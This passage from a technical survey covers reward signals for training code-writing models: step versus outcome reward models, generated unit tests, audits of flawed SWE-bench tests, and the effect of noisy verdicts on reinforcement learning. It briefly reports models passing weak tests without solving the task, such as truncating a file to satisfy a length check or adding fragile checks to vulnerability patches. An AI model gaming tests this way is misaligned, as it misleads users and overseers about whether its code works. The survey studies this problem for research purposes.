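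Sijwali and Saha's evidence is very limited. They tested each model on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid syntax for 60% of them, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning. It passed at least one test on only one problem, and the other versions passed no tests. They did not compare their reward with a pass-or-fail reward, which they list as future work. A program that prints "0" would earn 0.6 under their scheme, three times what it earned in *Agnostics*.

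### Learning from totals in theory

Even where successes are plentiful, it might take far more data to learn from one verdict per program than from a score for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. They consider a fixed collection of $n$ past attempts, each with $H$ steps, where the learner knows only the total reward $R$ of each attempt. The learner looks for a function $r$ that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible:

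$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\right)^2$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$, called the state, and $a_h$ is the action taken. Any method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how well a new way of acting would do is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

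where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new way of acting takes some action in some state and how often the past attempts did. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by about eight, which is a moderate cost compared with exponential growth.

The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out, with one step rated too high and the next too low. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same state, so that many beginnings combine with many endings. If the errors on the beginnings varied, the errors in the totals would vary too and could be detected.

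Attempts at writing a program rarely meet in this way, because a language model's state is normally the whole text so far, and two programs that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole attempts, which is much harder. Suppose the improved model is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of ten steps. If the state records only which step comes next, $C$ is 2. If it records the whole text, $C$ is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. $C$ is the same for methods that learn from step rewards, so the theorem still gives step labels no great advantage, but it no longer guarantees that a practical amount of data is enough for either kind of label. The theorem also assumes that the data already include good attempts, so it doesn't help a model that has yet to write its first passing program.

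They also prove that using Monte Carlo labels, which are raw success rates, as step rewards can make a model prefer the wrong course of action. In a two-step example, suppose the model that writes the completions succeeds half the time from the start. Route A begins with a step from which that model rarely succeeds, but the right second step always gives a correct program. Route B begins with a safer step and gives a correct program 80% of the time.

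| | Success rate after step 1 | Success rate after step 2 | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.2 + 0.7 = +0.5 |
| Route B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.3 + 0 = +0.3 |

Adding up the success rates favors route B, although route A is better. Adding up the changes in success rate ranks the routes correctly, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the final success rate minus the initial one. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these changes leads to the right choice whichever model writes the completions, provided the estimates are accurate and cover the relevant steps. The theory is a reason to reward progress instead of raw success rates, as Gan and colleagues' step labels roughly do. It does not prove that step scores are useless in practice.

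### Choosing programs with generated tests

PRMs have a clearer role in best-of-N selection, where the user has several candidate programs and no test suite. But a model can also write the missing tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write them. They generated the training tests with a larger model and kept only those that a trusted solution passed and that rejected wrong solutions. The system runs every candidate program on CodeRM-8B's tests and picks the one that passes the most.

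| Selection method | HumanEval+, Llama3-8B | HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | MBPP+, Llama3-8B | MBPP+, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6% | 83.0% | 49.2% | 71.6% |
| ArmoRM | 62.2% | 83.5% | 48.4% | 69.0% |
| Tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.0% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 75.2% |

ArmoRM scores whole solutions, but it is a general-purpose reward model, so the fact that generated tests beat it doesn't show that they are better than an ORM or a PRM trained on test verdicts. In separate experiments with up to 200 candidates and 100 tests per problem, using more tests consistently improved the choice of candidate, especially on hard problems. Adding candidates sometimes made the choice worse, as it had with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

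Generated tests often state the wrong expected result, and it seems odd that voting with them works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, explain when it does. Let $p$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

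$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)b$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the chance that the correct program wins approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. After training, their model's tests had $a = 0.365$ and $b = 0.091$. At those rates, $\mu$ is positive whenever more than about 13% of the tests are correct, because wrong programs rarely make the same mistake as a wrong test. On yes-or-no tasks, if a wrong program passes any given test half the time, most of the tests have to be correct.

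The calculation assumes that tests go wrong independently. In the CURE method, the same model writes the programs and the tests, so both may reflect the same misinterpretation of the task. If the model counts duplicates in `second_largest`, it will write tests that expect 5 for [5, 5, 3], and adding more of these tests will only strengthen the vote for the faulty program.

CURE trains both skills together. At each update the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem, and the trainer runs them all against each other and against a set of trusted tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, which is another form of partial credit. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. One that rejects any correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 4,500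 contest problems, with these results:

| | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 33.5% | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| Best of 16, before training | 45.1% | 33.4% | 12.5% |
| One attempt, after training | 40.5% | 32.1% | 12.1% |
| Best of 16, after training | 50.5% | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| Correct generated tests, before and after | 35.7%, 81.4% | 43.8%, 86.0% | 20.7%, 82.3% |

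Before training, only about a third of the LiveCodeBench tests were correct, yet using them to choose among solutions added almost 12 points. A stronger reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, gained much less from the training. Its best-of-16 score on LiveCodeBench rose from 80.0% to 80.6%.

In another experiment, tests written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model replaced trusted tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B. The improvement was comparable to that from trusted tests. However, the smaller model had learned from trusted tests, so this approach reduces the need for them but does not remove it.

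These gains are much larger than FunPRM's margin over an ORM, which was two problems out of 131, but the experiments used different generators, problems and numbers of candidates. A direct comparison would have to give FunPRM and a test writer the same candidates.

### Where step scores can still help

Generated tests can't help someone choose between candidate programs that can't be run. A program may need hardware or a private database that isn't available, or it may be unsafe to run because it deletes files or sends payments. A reward model only has to read the code. But that is true of an outcome reward model (ORM) as well as a process reward model (PRM), so it is a reason to prefer a PRM only if the PRM is better at judging finished programs, and there is little evidence that it is.

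Step scores have a more distinctive use in search. If a program will contain ten functions of similar length and the first one makes success impossible, stopping there avoids generating the other nine. Neither an ORM nor a test of the finished program can do this. But the scores must be accurate enough that the search doesn't discard good beginnings. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a tree search that ran into this difficulty. DeepSeek found the model that guided each step hard to train. It also had to limit how many ways the search could extend each partial solution, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre approach.

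Monte Carlo step labels depend on successes, which limits their use on problems that the model almost never solves. Step rewards seem most useful on these problems because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of failures. But if a model's chance of success is 0.09%, then 20 completions from the start of a program will include a correct one less than 2% of the time, and almost every early step will look hopeless. Step labels add information only if some later prefixes are easier to complete, if a stronger model writes the completions, or if the PRM can generalize from easier problems. A developer could also start with easier problems or put better advice in the prompt, both of which take less work than building a PRM.

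### What a fair comparison would need

Most published comparisons for code favor step scores, but the gains are small, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments, or depend on the number of attempts, as in Ye and colleagues'. In preliminary experiments, Gorinski and colleagues found that step scores didn't help and often did harm. But they had trained their scoring model only on complete programs and then applied it to partial ones, and they attribute the result to this mismatch. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about PRMs trained on labeled prefixes.

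None of these comparisons shows whether the compute spent on step scores would have helped more elsewhere. Without a PRM, the compute used to sample completions for labels could go toward larger groups, which would less often contain only failures. For mathematics, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that replacing final-answer labels with human step labels, as Lightman and colleagues did, improved performance about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would have. But that estimate relies on Lightman and colleagues' main comparison, which didn't isolate the effect of step labels.

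A decisive experiment would train three copies of one model on the same problems with the same total compute, counting the compute used to generate completions for labeling, to train and run any process reward model, and to execute tests. One copy would learn only from final pass-or-fail results and use the compute this saved for more attempts. Another would also get rewards for individual steps, based on how each step changed the success rate. A third would get credit for the share of tests its programs passed. The researchers would repeat each run several times and report results separately for problems that the model initially solved often, rarely and never. They would grade the final programs with stronger tests not used in training.

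The test set would also have to be much larger than usual. If two methods disagree on 10% of problems, researchers need about 2,000 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points. The same researchers could then compare an ORM, a PRM and generated tests as ways of choosing among the same candidate solutions, again with equal computing time. If step rewards helped only on problems the model rarely solved, developers could use them only for those problems and train on final results for the rest.

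## How often test suites give the wrong verdict

Training on final test results and using them to correct step scores both depend on the results being right. A result is wrong when an incorrect program passes (a false positive) or a correct program fails (a false negative). Both errors are much more common on some kinds of task than on others.

### Wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

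The test on [5, 5, 3] exposes the original error in `second_largest`. But the following program passes that test and the other two, and it is still wrong:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    top = second = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > top:
            top, second = n, top
        elif second < n < top:
            second = n
    return second
```

The program keeps track of the two largest numbers so far, but it starts both at 0, so it returns 0 whenever the second-largest number is negative. For [-1, -2, -3], the correct result is -2. None of the three tests contains a negative number.

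The same task can also produce a false negative. The list [5, 5] has no second-largest distinct number, and the specification doesn't define a result for it. One correct program might return `None` and another might raise an error. A test that expects `None` would wrongly fail the second.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a real example. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request) and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The hidden tests come from the change that originally resolved the issue. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type hints in the diagrams it draws. The project's developers happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file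 imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws the right diagrams can still fail, because the test file doesn't load without a function called `get_annotation`.

### Why a pass means less on a hard problem

The chance that a passing program is correct depends on the model as well as the tests. Let $p$ be the share of the model's programs that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong programs that pass, and $\beta$ the share of correct programs that fail. Bayes' theorem gives

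$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

Suppose 5% of wrong programs and all correct programs pass the tests. If the model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, then 1,000 attempts produce 200 correct programs and 800 wrong ones. All 200 correct programs and 40 of the wrong ones pass, so 83% of the passing programs are correct. If the model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, 10 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones pass, so only 17% of the passing programs are correct.

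| Share of attempts that are correct | Passes that are right if 5% of wrong programs pass | Passes that are right if 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

False negatives lower these figures further. If the suite also failed 30% of correct programs, the 17% would drop to 12%.

This limits what a developer can gain by sampling programs until one passes. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then graded them with the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For some of these models, accepted programs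 were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm that a faulty program can do. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $c$. If a passing program is correct with probability $q$, using it is worthwhile only when

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

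If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, $q$ has to exceed 80%. In the example above, passes on the problem that the model solves 20% of the time barely meet that threshold, and passes on the harder problem fall far short. In the paper's simulations on HumanEval, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. It was zero when the model was weak and errors were heavily penalized. Problems that take many attempts tend to be the ones the model rarely solves, and a pass is least reliable on those problems.

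Researchers had seen the same pattern in automated program repair before language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems search more kinds of patch could reduce the number of correct repairs they found, because they stopped at an early patch that passed. Another study found that some test setups for an older system didn't check the results properly. In one, the patched program was the PHP interpreter, which also helped to run its own tests.

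The early evidence for language models came from short programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind found that 30% to 60% of the solutions that passed the tests in existing datasets were wrong. They generated more tests for their own dataset of contest problems, CodeContests, which reduced the figure to 4%. The following year, Liu, Xia and colleagues released HumanEval+ as part of their EvalPlus project. It has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. These results made weak tests a familiar problem. More recent audits mostly examine tasks from real software projects, where tests that are too strict are also common.

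### Correct patches that fail

Developers usually write the tests in a SWE-bench task to confirm that their own fix works, and have no reason to make the tests accept every other possible fix. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. One test required a warning with exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI discarded every task that any reviewer had flagged as seriously flawed, which it acknowledged was probably too strict, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

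Many flawed tasks survived this screening. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't request. One such task came from a change that fixed three bugs in the same mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

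The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. The rate among those is probably much lower, though, because a model is unlikely to solve a task consistently if its tests reject most correct patches. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

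Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests. They gave two language models the description and tests of each task and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered yes. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the full benchmark. Its accuracy there may be lower, because the previously classified tasks were fairly clear cases and the two models agreed less often on the full benchmark.

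The flagged tasks were also much harder for AI systems. The 30 best submissions solved 31% of them on average, compared with 88% of the others. To find out whether strict tests were the reason, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. Counting them as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission's total. But the 61% probably includes some wrong patches, because a looser test can also accept those. When they had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too.

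SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, has similar problems, although its descriptions include extra requirements written by people. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit in which an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were classed as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

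A model can pass some broken tasks. The best model at the time passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. That is more than the number of sound tasks by either count (531 or 482), so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass. A model may also guess an unstated detail or have learned it in training. In its February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had learned from the release notes of Django, a web framework, about a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

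*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the benchmark from October, reports that 141 of the original 731 tasks (about 19%) had tests that depended on behavior, names or files the instructions didn't mention. The developers repaired 119 of these tasks and discarded the other 22.

SWE-Gym is similar to these benchmarks but is used to train models rather than measure them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited it by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for tests that might reject a correct patch. For each suspicious test, coding agents wrote alternative patches that followed the issue but differed from the original fix in the relevant detail. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected such a patch. The audit found 1,091 flawed tasks out of 2,001 (55%).

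Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative patch, but someone still has to judge whether the patch is a reasonable solution. The two AI models usually did this. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious tests without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 of them required information that neither the issue nor the project provided.

The errors were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct patches for 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This is another reason not to apply OpenAI's 59.4% figure to the tasks that o3 solved consistently.

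### Wrong patches that pass

A patch can also fix the reported problem but break something else. *Probe to Generate* (2026), which describes a method for adding tests, gives an example from Django. An issue calls for a change to the output of the function `escape()`, and code elsewhere that processes URLs has to change to match. The tests check only `escape()`, so a patch that leaves the URL code unchanged still passes.

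*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps in SWE-bench Verified. The system first adds tests for relevant code that the existing tests never run. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stronger suites rejected about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 submissions and changed the rank of all 30.

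*SWE-ABS* strengthens each suite before anyone submits a patch, whereas *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in each patch that has already passed. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for any that the patch may violate. It keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it. If the patch fails the test, a second agent decides whether the task required the behavior being tested.

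Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They rejected 1,545 attempts (34.4%). In one rejected attempt, the task required a compressed file to be smaller than another. The official test compared only their lengths, so the model passed by cutting the end off the file, which made the file invalid.

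These rejections lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. But *TestJack* examines only attempts that passed, so any correct patches that failed the tests still count as failures. The 33.2% may therefore be too low.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also measured false positives in their training tasks, after removing or repairing tasks whose tests were too strict. They labeled a passing patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a short script confirmed that it had broken existing behavior, meaning that the original code and the reference fix gave the same result on the script but the patch gave a different one. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were wrong by this standard, and another 37.3% were uncertain. The method misses patches that break nothing but don't completely fix the issue. Some of the 26.1% may also be acceptable, because when two of the researchers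 reviewed 15 of the patches labeled wrong, one agreed with the label on 10 and the other on 12.

The three projects used different patches and standards, but each classed between a fifth and about a third of passing patches as wrong. In SWE-Gym, between 19% and 36% of passing patches were wrong at every level of difficulty, including on tasks where all eight of the model's attempts passed, so the tests had caught none of the wrong patches. For simplicity, the earlier calculation used the same figure for every task, with 5% of wrong programs passing, but in practice that share ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the test suite. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that a subset of problems with poor tests accounted for much of the effect they measured.

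### What happens when people add tests

Adding tests to a suite can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but it can make more correct programs fail, because some of the new tests may be mistaken or check details that the task left open. Suppose that new tests reduce the share of wrong programs that pass from 5% to 1%, but also fail 10% of correct programs. For a problem that the model solves in 20% of attempts, this raises the share of passing programs that are correct from 83% to 96%. A developer who needs only one good program would gain from this. But if the correct programs that fail all solve the problem in the same unusual way, the suite rejects a valid method every time.

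*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* started with 12,275 contest problems and added 430,215 correctness tests. For each problem, the researchers drew 15 inputs from each of ten model-written generators, and kept a test only if human-written solutions agreed on the result.

When a solution previously marked correct failed a new test, it wasn't always clear whether the solution had been wrong all along, the test was invalid, or the whole problem was unsuitable. The researchers removed doubtful tests, solutions and problems, and accepted that they would lose some good ones. They also removed problems with few correct solutions, so the reduction to only 2,723 problems doesn't measure how many had bad tests.

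Requiring agreement between solutions works well when a task has one right result for each input and many people have solved it. It would remove a test such as [5, 5] for `second_largest` if some solutions returned `None` and others raised an error. But it can't catch a mistake that all the solutions share.

Tasks from software projects normally have only one trusted solution, the original fix. A generated test that simply records what this fix does may also record choices that the issue left open. Yao and colleagues report that an earlier tool, PatchDiff, found patches that behaved differently from the original fix, but that people could confirm an error in only 28.6% of those they reviewed. Most of the rest were impossible to judge either way. *TestJack* therefore writes tests from the task description and uses the original fix only to check the expected result.

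Zhang, Xu and colleagues were more cautious. They turned their confirmed examples of broken behavior into new tests, and kept a test only if the reference fix and every patch not labeled wrong passed it. The resulting 493 tests, which covered 143 tasks, caught only about a quarter of the false positives in a later sample of patches.

When a test is too strict, its developers can loosen it or add the missing requirement to the task description. Adding the requirement avoids accepting more wrong patches, but it can give away part of the solution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried adding requirements 588 times, and only 184 of the new descriptions passed a second audit without revealing the solution.

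### Which labels deserve to be called clean

*Relic* (2026), a work on teams of AI agents, offers a useful rule for judging a test suite. The suite may use inputs the developer has never seen, but it should check only requirements stated in the task. For example, if a task requires a program to accept any valid JSON file, a grader can fairly test it on an unseen one. A hidden test for YAML is unfair if the task mentions only JSON and CSV.

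Contest problems usually follow this rule. The statement defines which inputs are allowed, what the program must print and how long it may run. If the `second_largest` task were a contest problem, it would probably guarantee at least two distinct numbers or specify what to print otherwise. Correct solutions should therefore seldom fail. The main risk is that wrong ones pass, which developers can reduce by adding tests, as the AlphaCode results show. They can also check the new tests against the many human solutions that these problems often have.

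Zhang and colleagues trained *DreamPRM-Code* and *FunPRM* on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. It is reasonable to call the labels for such problems clean if the test suites are large and varied, though a small error rate can still matter on problems the model rarely solves. The original tests of HumanEval and MBPP miss too many errors for their labels to be called clean. The term is even less reasonable for tasks taken from software projects. The issues in those tasks were written by and for people who knew the project and could ask each other questions, so they often leave out details that the tests require.

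### What tests do not look at

Even a suite that gives the right verdict on every input it covers may not check everything a user cares about. Security is one example, because an attacker can look for inputs that nobody thought to test.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects. Benchmarks often grade a patch for a security bug by checking whether a known harmful input still crashes the program. Le and colleagues also ran the tests that each project's developers had written for their own fix. In one example, the PHP function `range()` crashes on a particular mixture of inputs. One patch stops the crash by rejecting every such mixture, including some that PHP should accept. It passes the crash check and the existing tests but fails the developers' new test.

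*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only about 61%. The difference may overstate the number of bad patches because the tests come from the original fix, as in SWE-bench, and some may reject correct alternatives. The `range()` test, however, is fair because it checks behavior that PHP is meant to support.

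In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities from 2026. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, and the same two models did most of the grading.

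Maintainability is harder to test, since two programs can give identical results even if one is much easier to read and change. *Skeleton Coding* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a program's structure in advance, states this limit mathematically. If every acceptable program behaves correctly, then for any set of tests that look only at results,

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{pass}) \le \frac{P(\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{correct behavior})}$$

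Suppose that 40% of a model's programs behave correctly, and 10% of all its programs both behave correctly and are easy to maintain. If an acceptable program must be both, passing more tests can't raise the chance that a program is acceptable above 25%, because the tests don't distinguish maintainable programs from others that behave correctly.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of the people who maintain the software. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.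 They accepted only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the models' results for the maintainers' strictness.

Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' passing patches. Some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't fix the issue or broke other code. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

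The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. METR took this as evidence that the tests seldom reject valid patches, which seems to conflict with the audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu. This may be partly because METR's sample was small and its maintainers applied a different standard. The audits assessed whether a patch did what the issue requested, while the maintainers could reject a working patch because of how it was written.

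## What wrong verdicts do to models trained on them

A model can learn from verdicts that are often wrong, as long as correct programs still earn more reward than wrong ones on average. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, changed a fifth of the verdicts in their training runs and saw little loss in performance. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied different kinds of error and found that some can leave a model almost unable to do a task it would otherwise have learned.

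A random error can change each time the checker grades a program, so the same wrong program might pass once and fail the next time. A persistent error gives the same wrong verdict every time. For example, the version of `second_largest` that starts both values at 0 passes any suite without negative numbers, however often the model writes it. Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but persistent ones don't. Most errors that audits find in test suites are persistent, because fixed tests normally give the same program the same verdict.

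### Random errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. To simulate errors, they sometimes inverted every test result for all 16 programs, counting passes as failures and failures as passes. They chose at random whether to do this each time the model returned to a problem. They then measured the average reward on 90 other problems without inverting any results.

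| Chance of inverting a group's results | Average reward late in training | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The estimated loss stays within one point up to 20% noise and is about two points at 30%, but the intervals include larger losses. The intervals also reflect only variation among the three to six training runs per setting, not how the results might differ on other problems.

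GRPO's formula for a program's advantage explains why the model can tolerate so much noise of this kind. Inverting the results replaces each reward $r_i$ with $1-r_i$, which changes the group's mean $\bar{r}$ to $1-\bar{r}$ and leaves the standard deviation $\sigma$ unchanged. The new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar{r})}{\sigma} = -\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma} = -A_i$$

If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

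$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

Before any limits on its size, the update is proportional to the advantages, so its expected value shrinks by the same factor. At 20% noise it is 60% of its clean size, and at 30% it is 40%. The expected update keeps its direction while $p$ is below 0.5, is zero at 0.5, and reverses above that. Each update is still full-sized, but some go in the wrong direction. When $p$ is below 0.5, the model still learns because the good updates outnumber the bad ones.

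Training at 20% noise doesn't necessarily run at exactly 60% of the normal speed, because GRPO limits how far one update can move the model's parameters and the optimizer rescales the updates. Plesner and colleagues also left one part of the reward uncorrupted, a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn to format its responses even at 50% noise.

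Inverting the results of a whole group is also a mild error. Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong and the reward is simply pass or fail. Inverting every result makes them all pass, but the rewards are still equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. If the error affects only one program, that program becomes the group's only pass, and training strongly reinforces it although it is wrong. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B finished with an average reward of 0.883 when errors affected whole groups. It finished with 0.863 when they affected programs separately and 0.852 when they affected test results separately, although each of those figures comes from only two runs.

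### A threshold for learning

Real suites seldom make both kinds of error equally often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general condition for learning. Let $\alpha$ again be the share of wrong programs that pass and $\beta$ the share of correct programs that fail. A correct program earns an average reward of $1-\beta$ and a wrong one earns $\alpha$. The difference is

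$$J = 1-\alpha-\beta$$

If both error rates equal $p$, then $J$ is $1-2p$, the same factor as before. Rad and colleagues model how the share of wrong attempts at a problem, $w$, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong programs gradually disappear. If it is negative, they take over. In this model, errors that leave $J$ above zero slow learning down but don't change where it ends.

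Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The results after training, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
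| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and almost stopped solving problems when it was slightly negative. This supports the prediction that the sign of $J$ determines whether the model gets better or worse. But training ended after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind, so the experiment can't show whether noisy training eventually catches up.

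The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, reports the same pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, 10% false positives lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks by 1.6 points, while 10% false negatives lowered it by 0.6.

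The threshold applies to each problem separately, so a dataset can meet it on average while some tasks do not. When the tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, nearly all correct patches fail and $\beta$ is close to 1. If some wrong patches pass, $J$ can be negative for that task even though it is high for the dataset as a whole.

### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

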